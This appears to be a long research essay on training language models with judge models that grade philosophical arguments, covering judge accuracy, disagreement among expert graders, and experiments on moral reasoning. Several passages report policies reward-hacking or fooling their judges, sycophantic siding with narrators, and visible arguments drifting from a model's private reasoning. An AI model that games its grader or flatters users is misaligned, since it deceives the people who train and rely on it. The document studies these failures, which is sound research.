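| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained judge's average rating | Untrained judge gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

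For a reward, mistakes at the top of the scale matter most. A policy rewarded by the untrained judge would have had many worthless critiques to imitate. But the 0% may partly reflect lower ratings overall. LMCA's average rating is just over 0.3, so a judge could learn to give 0.9 less often without getting better at spotting bad arguments. Ranking error also fell, so lower ratings can't be the whole explanation.

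The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent or confident writing for good argument. The researchers point out another possible explanation. Cooper and colleagues used judge models to choose which model-written critiques to include, favouring ones that the judges disagreed about or rated highly, so the bad critiques in the dataset are unusually good at fooling judges.

To test whether the trained judge relied on style, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques. The ratings hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the untrained judge. The results for Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five cases. The longer training run suggests that the weaker Mandarin results were partly due to stopping training too early.

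So the judge hasn't just memorised the wording of good and bad critiques. But as the researchers acknowledge, it could still rely on features that survive rewording. A critique that makes one specific point rather than several vague ones will still do so when translated into Mandarin, and specific critiques are probably better on average. A harder test would keep the style but break the argument, for instance by taking the good objection to Aunt Dahlia's second premise and aiming it at her first premise instead. A judge that follows the argument should then lower its rating from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

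The researchers have not yet used the judge as a reward. They call doing so a natural next step, but expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues support this expectation. Every policy they trained with a judge that scored without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking, and a judge's accuracy on fixed texts barely predicted how training would go. A trainer could have the judge reason before scoring, but would then lose ratings that are repeatable and take little compute.

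The judge also rates critiques, not essays, so it best fits a task where the policy reads an argument for keeping Ana's promise and writes the best objection it can. Writing objections is a large part of philosophy, but a policy could become very good at it without learning to build a position of its own. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA, so the policy would partly be learning what one researcher finds convincing.

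## How far do expert graders of philosophy disagree, and what limit does that set?

Expert graders often disagree about how good a philosophical argument is, which limits how closely any judge model can match their ratings. For training, the causes of disagreement matter as much as the amount. Collecting more ratings will fix a disagreement that arises because one expert misread a sentence, but it may just hide one that arises because only one expert has a particular intuition.

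### LMCA's rater test

Cooper and colleagues tested this on 52 critiques of 19 positions from LMCA. Four raters rated all 52 critiques, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, at first without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating for a reason, not just because others disagreed.

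The distance between two people's ratings of a critique is a weighted sum of the differences (Δ) between them:

distance = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

For very unclear critiques, only the overall and clarity ratings count.

| Ratings | Average distance from the raters' final average |
|---|---|
| Raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
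| Raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, the best model at the time, because the final average included each rater's own ratings. Comparing first ratings directly avoids this problem. Emery Cooper rated nearly the whole dataset, and three other raters had average distances from her of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared with her. On the same critiques, GPT-5's average distances from her were between 0.204 and 0.211. So the experts agreed with each other better than GPT-5 agreed with them, but the gap is smaller than in the table.

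Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average, but after she rechecked most of them, before any discussion, the distance fell to 0.077. She could also see judge models' ratings while rechecking, but felt they helped much less than rereading. A trainer with a small budget might therefore start by asking graders to read everything twice.

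### What the raters disagreed about

Large disagreements most often came from

- different interpretations of the position or the critique;
- different views on how much detail a critique needs in order to refute a position;
- substantive disagreement, such as whether a line of argument was basically right.

Critiques written by language models were especially hard to interpret. A model would sometimes make a good point and then continue in a way that suggested it hadn't understood the point. Raters might then disagree about whether to give credit for it. This is a problem for training, where a model writes every text.

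Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less, but three remained. One was about whether poverty makes people less free. The position text claims that a lack of money reduces people's ability to use their freedom but not the freedom itself, because only active interference by others can make a person unfree. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree.

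| Rating | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

All four agreed on what the critique attacks and that it would be fatal if it succeeded, but they disagreed about how compelling the example is. Someone who already thinks of freedom as the absence of interference may not find it odd that the two people differ. Under LMCA's rubric, raters are supposed to combine their own intuition with a guess at what most people would find intuitive, but that didn't resolve the disagreement.

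Cooper's and Oesterheld's ratings of this critique differ by 0.40, almost three times their average difference. A judge model trained on Cooper's ratings alone would learn to rate the critique as fairly weak, though the other three experts thought it was good.

Another critique received overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70. It was a response to the position that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households with compensation if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. LMCA's rubric gives little credit for a point that anyone holding the position would already have considered, and the raters disagreed about whether this was such a point.

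When raters' strength ratings fell between about 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, they usually could. GRPO doesn't account for where a gap falls on the scale, so it can turn a gap of 0.05 between two middling essays into a large difference in advantage, even if the experts couldn't say what the gap meant.

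### The limit on a judge's score

Suppose an expert's rating of a text is

X = T + E

where T is the average rating the text would get from all suitable experts, and E is how far this expert departs from that average. If T and E are unrelated, the reliability of a single rating is

ρ = var(T) / var(X)

where var is the variance. If two experts' departures are unrelated to each other, the correlation between their ratings is an estimate of ρ.

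Now suppose a judge model gives ratings J that are unrelated to E. Then J can match X only by matching T, so

corr(J, X) = corr(J, T) × √ρ

The judge's correlation with the true score T can't exceed 1, so its correlation with the expert can't exceed √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the expert's grades. If ρ is 0.6, even a judge whose scores matched T exactly would have a correlation of only 0.77 with the expert.

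Averaging several experts' ratings raises the limit, because their individual departures partly cancel. The average of k ratings has a reliability of

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Raters per text | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

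Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 0.85 for LMCA from the agreement between raters, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72 by the formula above. More than half of the critiques have only one rating. If 0.72 were the reliability of a single rating, having four experts rate every critique would raise the ceiling to about 0.95.

An evaluation that uses a single reference rater, like the one by Dhoot and colleagues, can't average out that rater's peculiarities, so its target includes all of them.

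The limit on a judge model's agreement with an expert is higher than the agreement between two experts. If two experts' grades correlate at 0.6 (a reliability of 0.6), a perfect judge's grades would correlate with either expert's at 0.77. So a judge model that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, as some models did on debate speeches, is roughly as good as one more expert and could still improve.

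A judge can also exceed the limit without judging arguments better. The derivation assumes that the judge's ratings are unrelated to E, the expert's personal departures. But a judge trained on one person's ratings can learn that person's habits, such as a dislike of thought experiments, and then predict part of E as well as T. This is a concern for the judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, and a good reason to test it on raters whose ratings were not used to train it.

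Reliability also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Suppose that across a whole dataset, T has a variance of 0.6 and E has a variance of 0.4, so reliability is 0.6. The rollouts in a GRPO group probably differ less, because they all come from the same policy and answer the same prompt. If the variance of T within a group is only 0.2 and E is unchanged, reliability falls to 0.33 and the limit to 0.58. LMCA's ceiling of 0.85 may therefore be too high for the within-group comparisons used in training.

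### What the limit means for training

Graders' random errors mostly cancel out over many texts, like the noise in a judge model's scores, so a limit of 0.77 doesn't mean that training has to go wrong 23% of the time.

A bias that all the graders share doesn't average out. Suppose that essays on Ana's promise with an original argument deserve ratings 0.1 higher than conventional essays, but every grader takes 0.15 off for an unfamiliar argument. The estimated gap then approaches −0.05 as the ratings accumulate, and training discourages the better essays. Measuring reliability doesn't reveal this bias, because graders who make the same mistake agree with each other. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) criticises educational AI for relying too heavily on agreement between raters, which is also a problem here.

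Graders can share errors unrelated to philosophy, such as those caused by the order in which they read the essays. *Docimologie critique* (Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse, 2004) describes research in which the same exam script got different marks depending on whether it followed a very good script or a very weak one. If all the graders read the essays in the same order, they may all make this error, and it will look like agreement.

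Averaging the ratings of graders from opposing schools favours compromise, as does averaging scores from rubrics based on different moral theories. A cautious essay can get the highest reward even if neither school thinks it is the best, and adding more graders doesn't change this.

A trainer can detect such a split only by keeping each grader's ratings, not just the average. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) surveys argument-quality datasets that do this. One dataset has 20 raters for each of its 100 items, while another has only one rater for each of its 494 arguments, so it can't be used to measure disagreement.

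### How well do essay markers agree?

University marking provides a rough check from outside LMCA. In *Judgment calls*, Attwood (2008) reports that ten philosophers at British universities marked the same first-year essay on Descartes's arguments that mind and body are distinct. Eight gave it between 53 and 66 out of 100. One gave it 17 out of 20 but described it as a good upper second, which normally means 60 to 69 out of 100. The tenth gave it zero because it closely paraphrased a textbook.

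The eight marks have a mean of 59.5 and a standard deviation of 4. Several of the philosophers found this reassuring, particularly since they had no shared marking criteria and didn't know what the course had covered. But a letter to Times Higher Education pointed out that most university essays get between 50 and 70, so the disagreement has to be judged against that narrow spread. If the marks for a whole class had a standard deviation of 6, a marking error of 4 would imply a reliability of only 1 − 16/36, or 0.56.

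The zero shows that not every outlier is noise. Only one marker recognised the paraphrasing. George MacDonald Ross, then director of the national centre for teaching philosophy, called the mark astute, though other markers thought it too harsh for a first-year student. Averaging the marks would have mostly hidden the objection, and a rule that drops disputed texts would have discarded the essay without anyone learning why it was disputed.

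Studies of more than one essay are less reassuring. Gibbs (2024), in *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement*, recalls a review of university marking across many disciplines. In some of the studies, who marked the work explained more of the variation in marks than who wrote it. That would put reliability below 0.5, and the limit for a judge model below 0.71.

In a French study from the 1930s, five examiners marked each of 100 old scripts from the baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam. According to DSDEN 74, a local education office in France, the largest gap between two marks for the same script was 12 points out of 20 in philosophy and 9 in mathematics. The researchers also estimated how many markers it would take before adding another hardly changed the average.

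| Subject | Markers needed |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | 127 |
| French composition | 78 |
| Physics | 16 |
| Mathematics | 13 |

Gilles and Leclercq (1995), in *Procédures d’évaluation adaptées à des grands groupes d’étudiants universitaires*, give the same figures for philosophy, French and physics.

How much disagreement the figure of 127 markers implies depends on what counts as a stable average. If the target was a reliability of 0.99, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a single philosophy marker had a reliability of 0.44, and four markers together 0.76. If the target was 0.95, a single marker's reliability was only 0.13. In either case, there was about ten times as much disagreement in philosophy as in mathematics, relative to the real differences between scripts. The scripts were school essays from nearly a century ago, so I wouldn't use these numbers to predict how professional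 philosophers would rate arguments today.

Markers differ in more than strictness. In *La loterie des notes au bac* (Suchaut, 2008), 66 teachers each marked three baccalauréat scripts in economics and social sciences. One script got marks from 5 to 16 out of 20, and teachers who were strict with one script weren't reliably strict with the others. GRPO cancels out a grader's general strictness, but not disagreements about which texts are better.

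The French education office also describes a physiology professor who marked 37 scripts again after three and a half years. His new marks correlated with his old ones at 0.58, about as well as with two colleagues' marks. A woman who knew no physiology then marked the same scripts, and her marks correlated with the professors' at 0.51. If the reliability of the professors' marks was about 0.58, the limit on any marker's correlation with them was 0.76, and hers was two thirds of that. A judge model with a similar correlation might also be responding mainly to good organisation and fluent prose.

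Stricter criteria reduce disagreement somewhat. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* reports that examiners generally agree more on exams with structured questions than on essays, and more when the mark scheme leaves less to judgment. But one French group spent over 15 hours agreeing on a detailed marking scheme and still gave one script marks ranging from 4 to 13 out of 20. When an answer was unclear, markers disagreed about whether its reasoning was good or bad. A rubric can also raise agreement by measuring something that is easier to judge but less useful to the trainer. For example, graders will agree almost perfectly on whether an essay mentions an objection.

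### How well do journal referees agree?

Journal referees seem closer to the experts a trainer would want, because they judge professionals' original arguments. But there is little direct evidence on how well they agree about an argument's quality, and apparently none from philosophy. Thelwall and Hołyst say in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?* that no earlier study had tested whether referees can judge those three qualities effectively. Their own data come from physics, where referees can check many of the derivations.

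Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023) includes a proposal that referees should say both how cogent a paper's central arguments are and whether most other experts would share their verdict. The proposal is accompanied by a complaint that philosophy referees give too much weight to judgments that are often idiosyncratic.

A trainer could likewise ask graders for both their own rating and a prediction of most experts' ratings. If Cooper had rated the critique about freedom at 0.35 but predicted that most experts would rate it at 0.7, the trainer would know that the low rating reflected a personal intuition. Graders might predict their colleagues' ratings badly, but the trainer could easily check by asking the colleagues.

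### Would the wider profession agree as well?

LMCA's raters probably agree more than a random sample of philosophers would. The four who rated the whole test set wrote the dataset's paper together, and in the later announcement of the benchmark, three of them and Cooper gave their affiliation as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The graders had used the same rubric and discussed many of the same arguments, so they may share assumptions about what makes a good critique.

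Sue Bloxham, a researcher on assessment, similarly said of the Descartes essay in Attwood's article that two tutors in one department may agree on a grade fairly easily, so it is important to look at differences between groups of tutors. LMCA's raters may have moved closer together after discussion because they noticed things they had missed, or because they came to share one group's way of reading arguments. Their instructions guarded against simple deference, but not against being persuaded by a colleague's reasons that wouldn't persuade an outsider.

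To see how much this could matter, suppose that 0.5 of the variance in a single rating comes from quality as the whole profession would judge it, 0.2 from leanings that a team shares, and 0.3 from individual error. Ratings from two members of the same team would then correlate at 0.7, and ratings from two experts on different teams at 0.5. The table gives the correlation between the raters' average and the profession's view.

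| Raters | All from one team | Each from a different team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A judge model that perfectly reproduced the average grade of four teammates would have a correlation of 0.80 with the profession's view, however well it scored on that team's benchmark. Four experts from different teams would cost about the same, and their average grade would be a better training target.

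Nobody seems to have measured how much ratings of philosophical arguments depend on the team that gives them. One way would be to have a second panel of philosophers, from other departments and traditions, rate and discuss LMCA's 52 test critiques without seeing the original ratings. If the two panels' final averages agreed closely, the ceiling of 0.85 would seem to depend on the arguments themselves. If each panel agreed internally but not with the other, the ceiling would depend mostly on who was chosen for the panel.

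## Does rewarding good argument make a model reason better?

In the most direct test so far, rewarding a model for good arguments made it more decisive but did not improve its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas. They hypothesized that a model that argues better will also judge better. If so, a trainer who can't check the verdict on Ana's promise can still improve it by rewarding the arguments.

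### Dilemmas from novels

The training worked like this:

1. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky. It also translated each dilemma into formal logic, as a premise and two duties.
2. A logic solver checked that a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both. This left 156 dilemmas.
3. The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical theories (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which gave 780 prompts.
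4. The policy, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments for each prompt. It had to resolve the dilemma strictly within the assigned theory.
5. The policy then judged its own arguments. It compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 judgments per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
6. The Rao–Kupper formula turned the judgments into scores, and a penalty lowered the scores of arguments that were long for their group.

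Before each verdict, the judge considered the 15 qualities of argument that Wachsmuth and colleagues list under logic, rhetoric and dialectic. It judged each of those three aspects as well as overall quality, but only the overall verdict affected the reward. The researchers masked the model's private reasoning, meaning that training applied only to the words of the finished argument that followed it.

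The solver was meant to rule out easy compromises. Ana's case would pass only if its premise excluded every way of raising the money except selling the piano. But the solver checks only the translation of the story, which can be wrong. The worked example in the instructions to Gemma-4 31B, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would fail the check because its premise already states that he stole the bread. The translation also can't express that one duty outweighs the other, which is what many real dilemmas are about.

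### How good was the judge?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that crowdworkers had rated. When the 4B judge preferred the same argument regardless of which was shown first, it agreed with the crowdworkers 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 55.0% when the crowdworkers rated the two arguments about equally and 93.3% when they strongly preferred one.

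The judge gave no consistent verdict on 33.5% of the pairs, so it picked the crowdworkers' choice in both orders on only 52% of all pairs. The 31B model was inconsistent on just 10.7% of pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers on 80.4% of the rest, or 72% of all pairs.

The 31B model also agreed well with experts. On the debate posts that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected, its rank correlation with each of three expert annotators was between 0.45 and 0.47, while the experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55. This result is encouraging for larger judges, but the 31B model did not assign any rewards in this experiment.

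The judge shared its weights with the policy, so training the policy to write better arguments also changed the judge. It became less reliable, as the share of pairs without a consistent verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. On pairs where it was consistent both before and after training, its agreement with people stayed at about 82%.

Tests on human arguments were also misleading about what the judge would reward. On those arguments, the 4B judge's overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric most often, which suggested that training might mainly reward persuasive writing. On the policy's own arguments, the overall reward instead followed dialectic most closely (a correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53). However, these labels came from the judge itself, and nobody checked whether what it labeled dialectic was any good.

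### A more commanding style

Each prompt appeared twice in training, so the researchers could compare the policy's first arguments with its later ones. Of the 101 writing features they measured, 58 changed in the same direction in all three training runs.

The use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, partly because answers became longer. The rise was 0.26 after adjusting for length. The reward favoured these words more than any other feature. Sentences became shorter and simpler, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists.

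"Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, while words like "thus" became more common. In an early version of a Kantian argument about execution, a being with dignity has unconditional worth "because it is a rational agent". A later version included the statement that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus", which is an instruction rather than a reason.

One pair of sentences is weak evidence, and an argument can give reasons without the word "because". But a decline in "though" and "even if" is slightly worrying for philosophy, since writers often use them to concede a point before answering it. The decline is also odd because the policy's reward tracked dialectic, which is supposed to include answering objections.

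The new style was much the same for all five theories. When the policy argued as a Kantian, it even used fewer Kantian terms than before, 18.9 per 1,000 words instead of 21.9. So training did not turn it into a follower of one school. It learned to argue for any of them in the same confident voice. ("Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every theory except Kantian ethics, so the researchers call the style decisive rather than dogmatic.)

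The arguments grew from 780 to 1,078 words, while the private reasoning before them shrank from 392 to 265. The length penalty compared each argument only with others in its group, so it could not stop them all from growing together. Within groups, the penalty had cancelled the judge's preference for longer arguments, so the researchers see the growth as a side effect of the new style rather than as gaming.

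### Firmer verdicts, but not better ones

The researchers then tested the model on three sets of questions it had not trained on:

- MoralChoice describes a situation and two possible actions. The test is whether the model's choice survives when the two options swap places.
- ELEPHANT contains 1,391 posts from people asking for advice about everyday conflicts.
- MORABLES asks which of five morals fits a fable.

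| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whoever was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows show a large gain in decisiveness. The model also recognised a scenario as ambiguous slightly more often (19.1% of the time, up from 16.0%), so the gain didn't come from ignoring difficulty. The other three rows come closer to measuring good judgment, and none improved meaningfully.

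A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it always answered that promises must be kept, its verdict on Ana would never depend on which option came first. Swapping the options only tests whether their order affects the verdict, and a model can stop making that mistake without reasoning any better.

The third row measures sycophancy. The model is given each person's account of a conflict in turn, and it fails if it sides with the narrator both times. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a similar test, counting how often a model tells both parties that they were not at fault. It warns that some models give almost the same answer to every post. A high score can therefore come from this habit or from flattery, though neither is good moral judgment.

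Accepting the user's framing is a subtler failure. Suppose Ana writes that her friend would obviously want her to be happy, and asks how to sell the piano without feeling guilty. A response that accepts this gives her advice about guilt, but a better one asks whether her friend would have wanted her to sell it.

The absolute figures for framing mean very little, because the model graded its own responses. When the 31B model graded the same responses, the rate of accepting the framing was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The two graders agreed on individual responses barely more often than chance. The rate rose under both graders, however, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

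Putting well-chosen examples in the prompt made the model more consistent than training did. With four such examples, the untrained model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time and sided with both narrators 26.8% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its responses. With four random examples, it changed its verdict 4.3% of the time and accepted the framing 81.4% of the time. If random examples can improve consistency this much, consistency is weak evidence of careful moral reasoning.

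De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the easiest premises to use are those already in the prompt. The training task may have encouraged this. Every prompt supplied the facts and a moral theory, and the model was supposed to accept both and was never rewarded for questioning a premise.

### Changing the dilemmas and the training

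Two further runs each changed one part of the design. One also trained the private reasoning, and the other used dilemmas from a language model instead of from novels.

Both runs made verdicts about as stable as the main run did, and made the model more likely to side with every narrator, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points. The run with artificial dilemmas reproduced most of the change in style at nearly full strength, so the commanding style seems to come from the reward rather than from Victor Hugo's writing.

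Training the private reasoning reduced the change in style and recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables. But it made the model accept the user's framing 5.8 points more often than in the main run. Its reasoning became 47% longer, but this did not lead it to question premises more often.

With masking, the overlap in wording between the private reasoning and the finished argument fell by 35%, even though training never directly targeted the reasoning. The written argument may therefore have become a less accurate guide to how the model reached its verdict, though different wording can still express the same reasons.

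### Did the arguments get better?

Nobody knows whether the trained model's arguments were better than the original model's, because no person rated them and the researchers had tested the judge only on arguments written by people. If the arguments improved but the verdicts did not, arguing well may do little for moral judgment. The experiment did not test the hypothesis if only the judge's scores improved.

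The second possibility seems quite likely. The judge was a 4-billion-parameter model. Swapping the order of the two arguments reversed its preference on 29.9% of human-written pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards. It may also have favoured arguments that sounded like its own. No run used a fixed judge or a larger one, so the experiment can't separate the effects of rewarding argument quality from those of a weak model judging itself.

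A fairly small follow-up study would settle part of this. Philosophers could compare the original and trained models' arguments on 100 of the dilemmas, without knowing which model wrote each argument. If they preferred the original model's arguments or saw no difference, the next step would be to build a better judge. If they clearly preferred the trained model's arguments, the flat results on moral judgment would be much more interesting.

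Another reason for caution is that the researchers ran each setup once, so their error margins reflect differences between test questions but not between training runs. Some of the changes were also small. The tests make assumptions that may not always hold, since each fable has only one official moral and a user's framing is sometimes reasonable. Still, all three runs showed the same pattern of firmer verdicts without better judgment.

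### Other attempts to train moral reasoning

*MoralReason*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, rewards the verdict more than the argument. Its scenarios come from MoralChoice, and each offers two actions. For example, a soldier can kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, or refuse to. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the answer key. In the soldier's case, the utilitarian answer was to kill and the other two were to refuse.

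The reward had two parts:

- 3 points for choosing the target theory's action, −1 for choosing the other, and −3 for an unclear decision;
- 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords that appeared in the reasoning, up to a maximum of 2.

The cap prevents keywords from making a wrong choice score higher than a right one. But GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and each group here had only four rollouts. If all four chose the same action, training favored some reasoning over others based only on keywords. A model could earn keyword points by mentioning duties and rights without connecting either to the case. The reward also scored an unclear decision lower than a wrong one, which directly teaches decisiveness.

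A separate policy was trained for each theory and tested on 50 new scenarios where the theories disagreed. The alignment scores measure how well a model's choices fit each of the three theories relative to the others, and they add up to 1.

| Target theory | Score before | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

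The policies clearly learned something that carried over to new cases, at least for utilitarianism. However, the score magnifies differences between the theories, so 0.964 doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96% of the time. The researchers also chose the best point in training using the same 50 scenarios on which they report scores, which inflates the results. The deontological policy peaked halfway through training and then got worse, and the virtue policy never improved on its starting point.

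Whatever the right scores are, they measure agreement with Claude's idea of each theory, not the quality of the argument.

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* used MoReBench's rubrics as a reward and reported a large gain on those same rubrics. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.37 to 0.67 with the most successful algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Ordinary GRPO reached 0.54. The paper included no test outside MoReBench, so the gain could come from better moral reasoning or from mentioning more of the considerations that such rubrics list.

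One example suggests that mentioning more considerations was at least part of it. In the example, a fashion blogger has to decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. The researchers printed six answers, two from each of three training methods. All six described the situation, listed pros and cons for both options, and recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately to the brand. If essays on Ana's promise followed the same pattern, they would all advise her to speak to her friend's family and look for the money elsewhere. That may be sensible, but it avoids the philosophical question of whether the promise still binds her. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the logic solver to exclude answers that avoid the question in this way.

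The researchers also found that high-scoring answers to moral questions were more alike than those in mathematics, and concluded that good moral reasoning clusters around a few appropriate approaches. But the reward defined which answers counted as good, so if the rubrics and the small judge gave higher scores to one template, high-scoring answers would look alike even if there were many good ways to reason about the case.

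Of these three projects, only the one by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested for something the reward had not directly measured. It was also the only one with disappointing results, and the two facts may be connected.

### Arguments with an answer key

Some researchers avoid the problem by training on arguments about questions with known answers. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a factual claim. A second model scores the arguments, and a formula combines the scores into an overall strength for the claim. The reward is highest when that strength leads to the correct verdict. A persuasive argument for a false claim therefore tends to lower the reward.

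*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trains models on scientific argumentation with GRPO, and likewise rewards correct answers. A separate part of the reward formula reduces the reward for a correct answer if its reasoning falls below a minimum standard. This makes sense because rewarding only correct verdicts would also encourage bad arguments for true claims.

Neither method can train a model directly on Ana's promise, because nobody has a verified answer to grade against. A trainer would have to hope that habits learned on factual claims carry over to cases like this one.

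*RebuttalAgent* (2026), by contrast, trains a model to answer academic peer reviewers, and the model scores its own replies to make them more convincing. That is a reasonable goal for someone who wants a paper accepted, but when the reviewer is right, the most convincing reply may not be the best argument.

### Philosophers grade models, which grade their successors

A more ambitious proposal tries to improve the judge along with the policy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls it the escalating ladder plan:

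1. Philosophers grade models on how well they reason, and developers train the models to do better.
2. The improved models grade the next generation.
3. That generation grades the one after it, and so on.

Graders would reward how well a model argues rather than whether they agree with its conclusion, though they could treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as evidence of bad reasoning. Developers could also train several separate lines of models and trust a conclusion more when those lines converge on it.

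The appeal of rewarding good argument is that people's own abilities would no longer limit how well a model reasons. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. If so, human grading alone won't be enough.

The plan depends on the premise that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a reader can tell that the influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy without being able to match him. One reader of the newsletter where the research organisation Forethought published the proposal replied that this premise is not at all obvious.

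Some philosophy seems easier to judge than to produce. A clever counterexample, for instance, is often easy to recognise. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers could see that they worked, though few would have thought of them. But a new way of thinking about a whole subject may take decades to assess. David Hume's first major book, now a classic, had a poor reception when it appeared.

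The example of Parfit also makes recognition look easier than it is. Readers today know his reputation and can consult a large literature on his arguments, but a grader of anonymous model-written essays has neither. Parfit's writing also wasn't selected from thousands of attempts to earn a high grade from one particular grader. A grader who is good at recognising good philosophy in ordinary writing may be much worse at judging texts selected to please that grader, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found when a small policy learned to fool a stronger judge.

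People can also read less carefully than they write. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who contrasts "nodding along while reading something" with producing a text oneself. He was explaining why an author who only checks AI-written prose may let an imprecise word pass. Graders presumably do the same, and an essay that uses "bond" in two senses depends on that inattention.

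In the comments on that article, a lecturer describes marking 49 exam scripts and comparing his marks with Claude's. He concluded that Claude had done better, because he had missed points, been too lenient at times and too harsh at others, and favoured neat handwriting. This is one person's account of a short-answer exam, but it points to a real advantage of model graders, which is that reading bad handwriting doesn't tire them.

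### What could go wrong on the ladder

The ladder works only if each generation grades better than the last, and better writing doesn't guarantee that. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, training a model on its own verdicts made its judging less consistent. The model was small and had no separate training as a judge, so a larger model with that training would probably do better. Training the judge on expert ratings, as Cooper and colleagues' dataset allows, would be an obvious place to start.

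Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each generation of graders agrees with the previous one on 95% of pairs of essays, and the disagreements are random. The tenth generation would then agree with the original philosophers on

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.67

or 67% of pairs. Some departures from the philosophers' judgments would be improvements, which is the whole purpose of the plan. But a philosopher who sees a tenth-generation model disagree with her can't easily tell whether it has corrected her mistake or inherited nine generations of other models' mistakes.

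Convergence between models would be weaker evidence than it seems, because models learn from much of the same text and may share its errors. Kim and colleagues found that five leading models mostly made the same arguments on debate questions where human writers made many different ones. If five models agree that Ana must keep the piano, their agreement may come more from their training data than from sound reasoning about promises. Convergence would be stronger evidence if the models were trained on different texts by different methods, especially if they disagreed at first.

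Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally good philosophers. The ladder could then produce increasingly skilful defenders of incompatible views. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that sufficiently competent philosophers will probably see that some moral theories are true, much as competent biologists see that evolution is true. But biologists had fossils and, later, DNA as evidence, and it is less clear what the equivalent evidence would be in ethics.

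### Plausible is not the same as true

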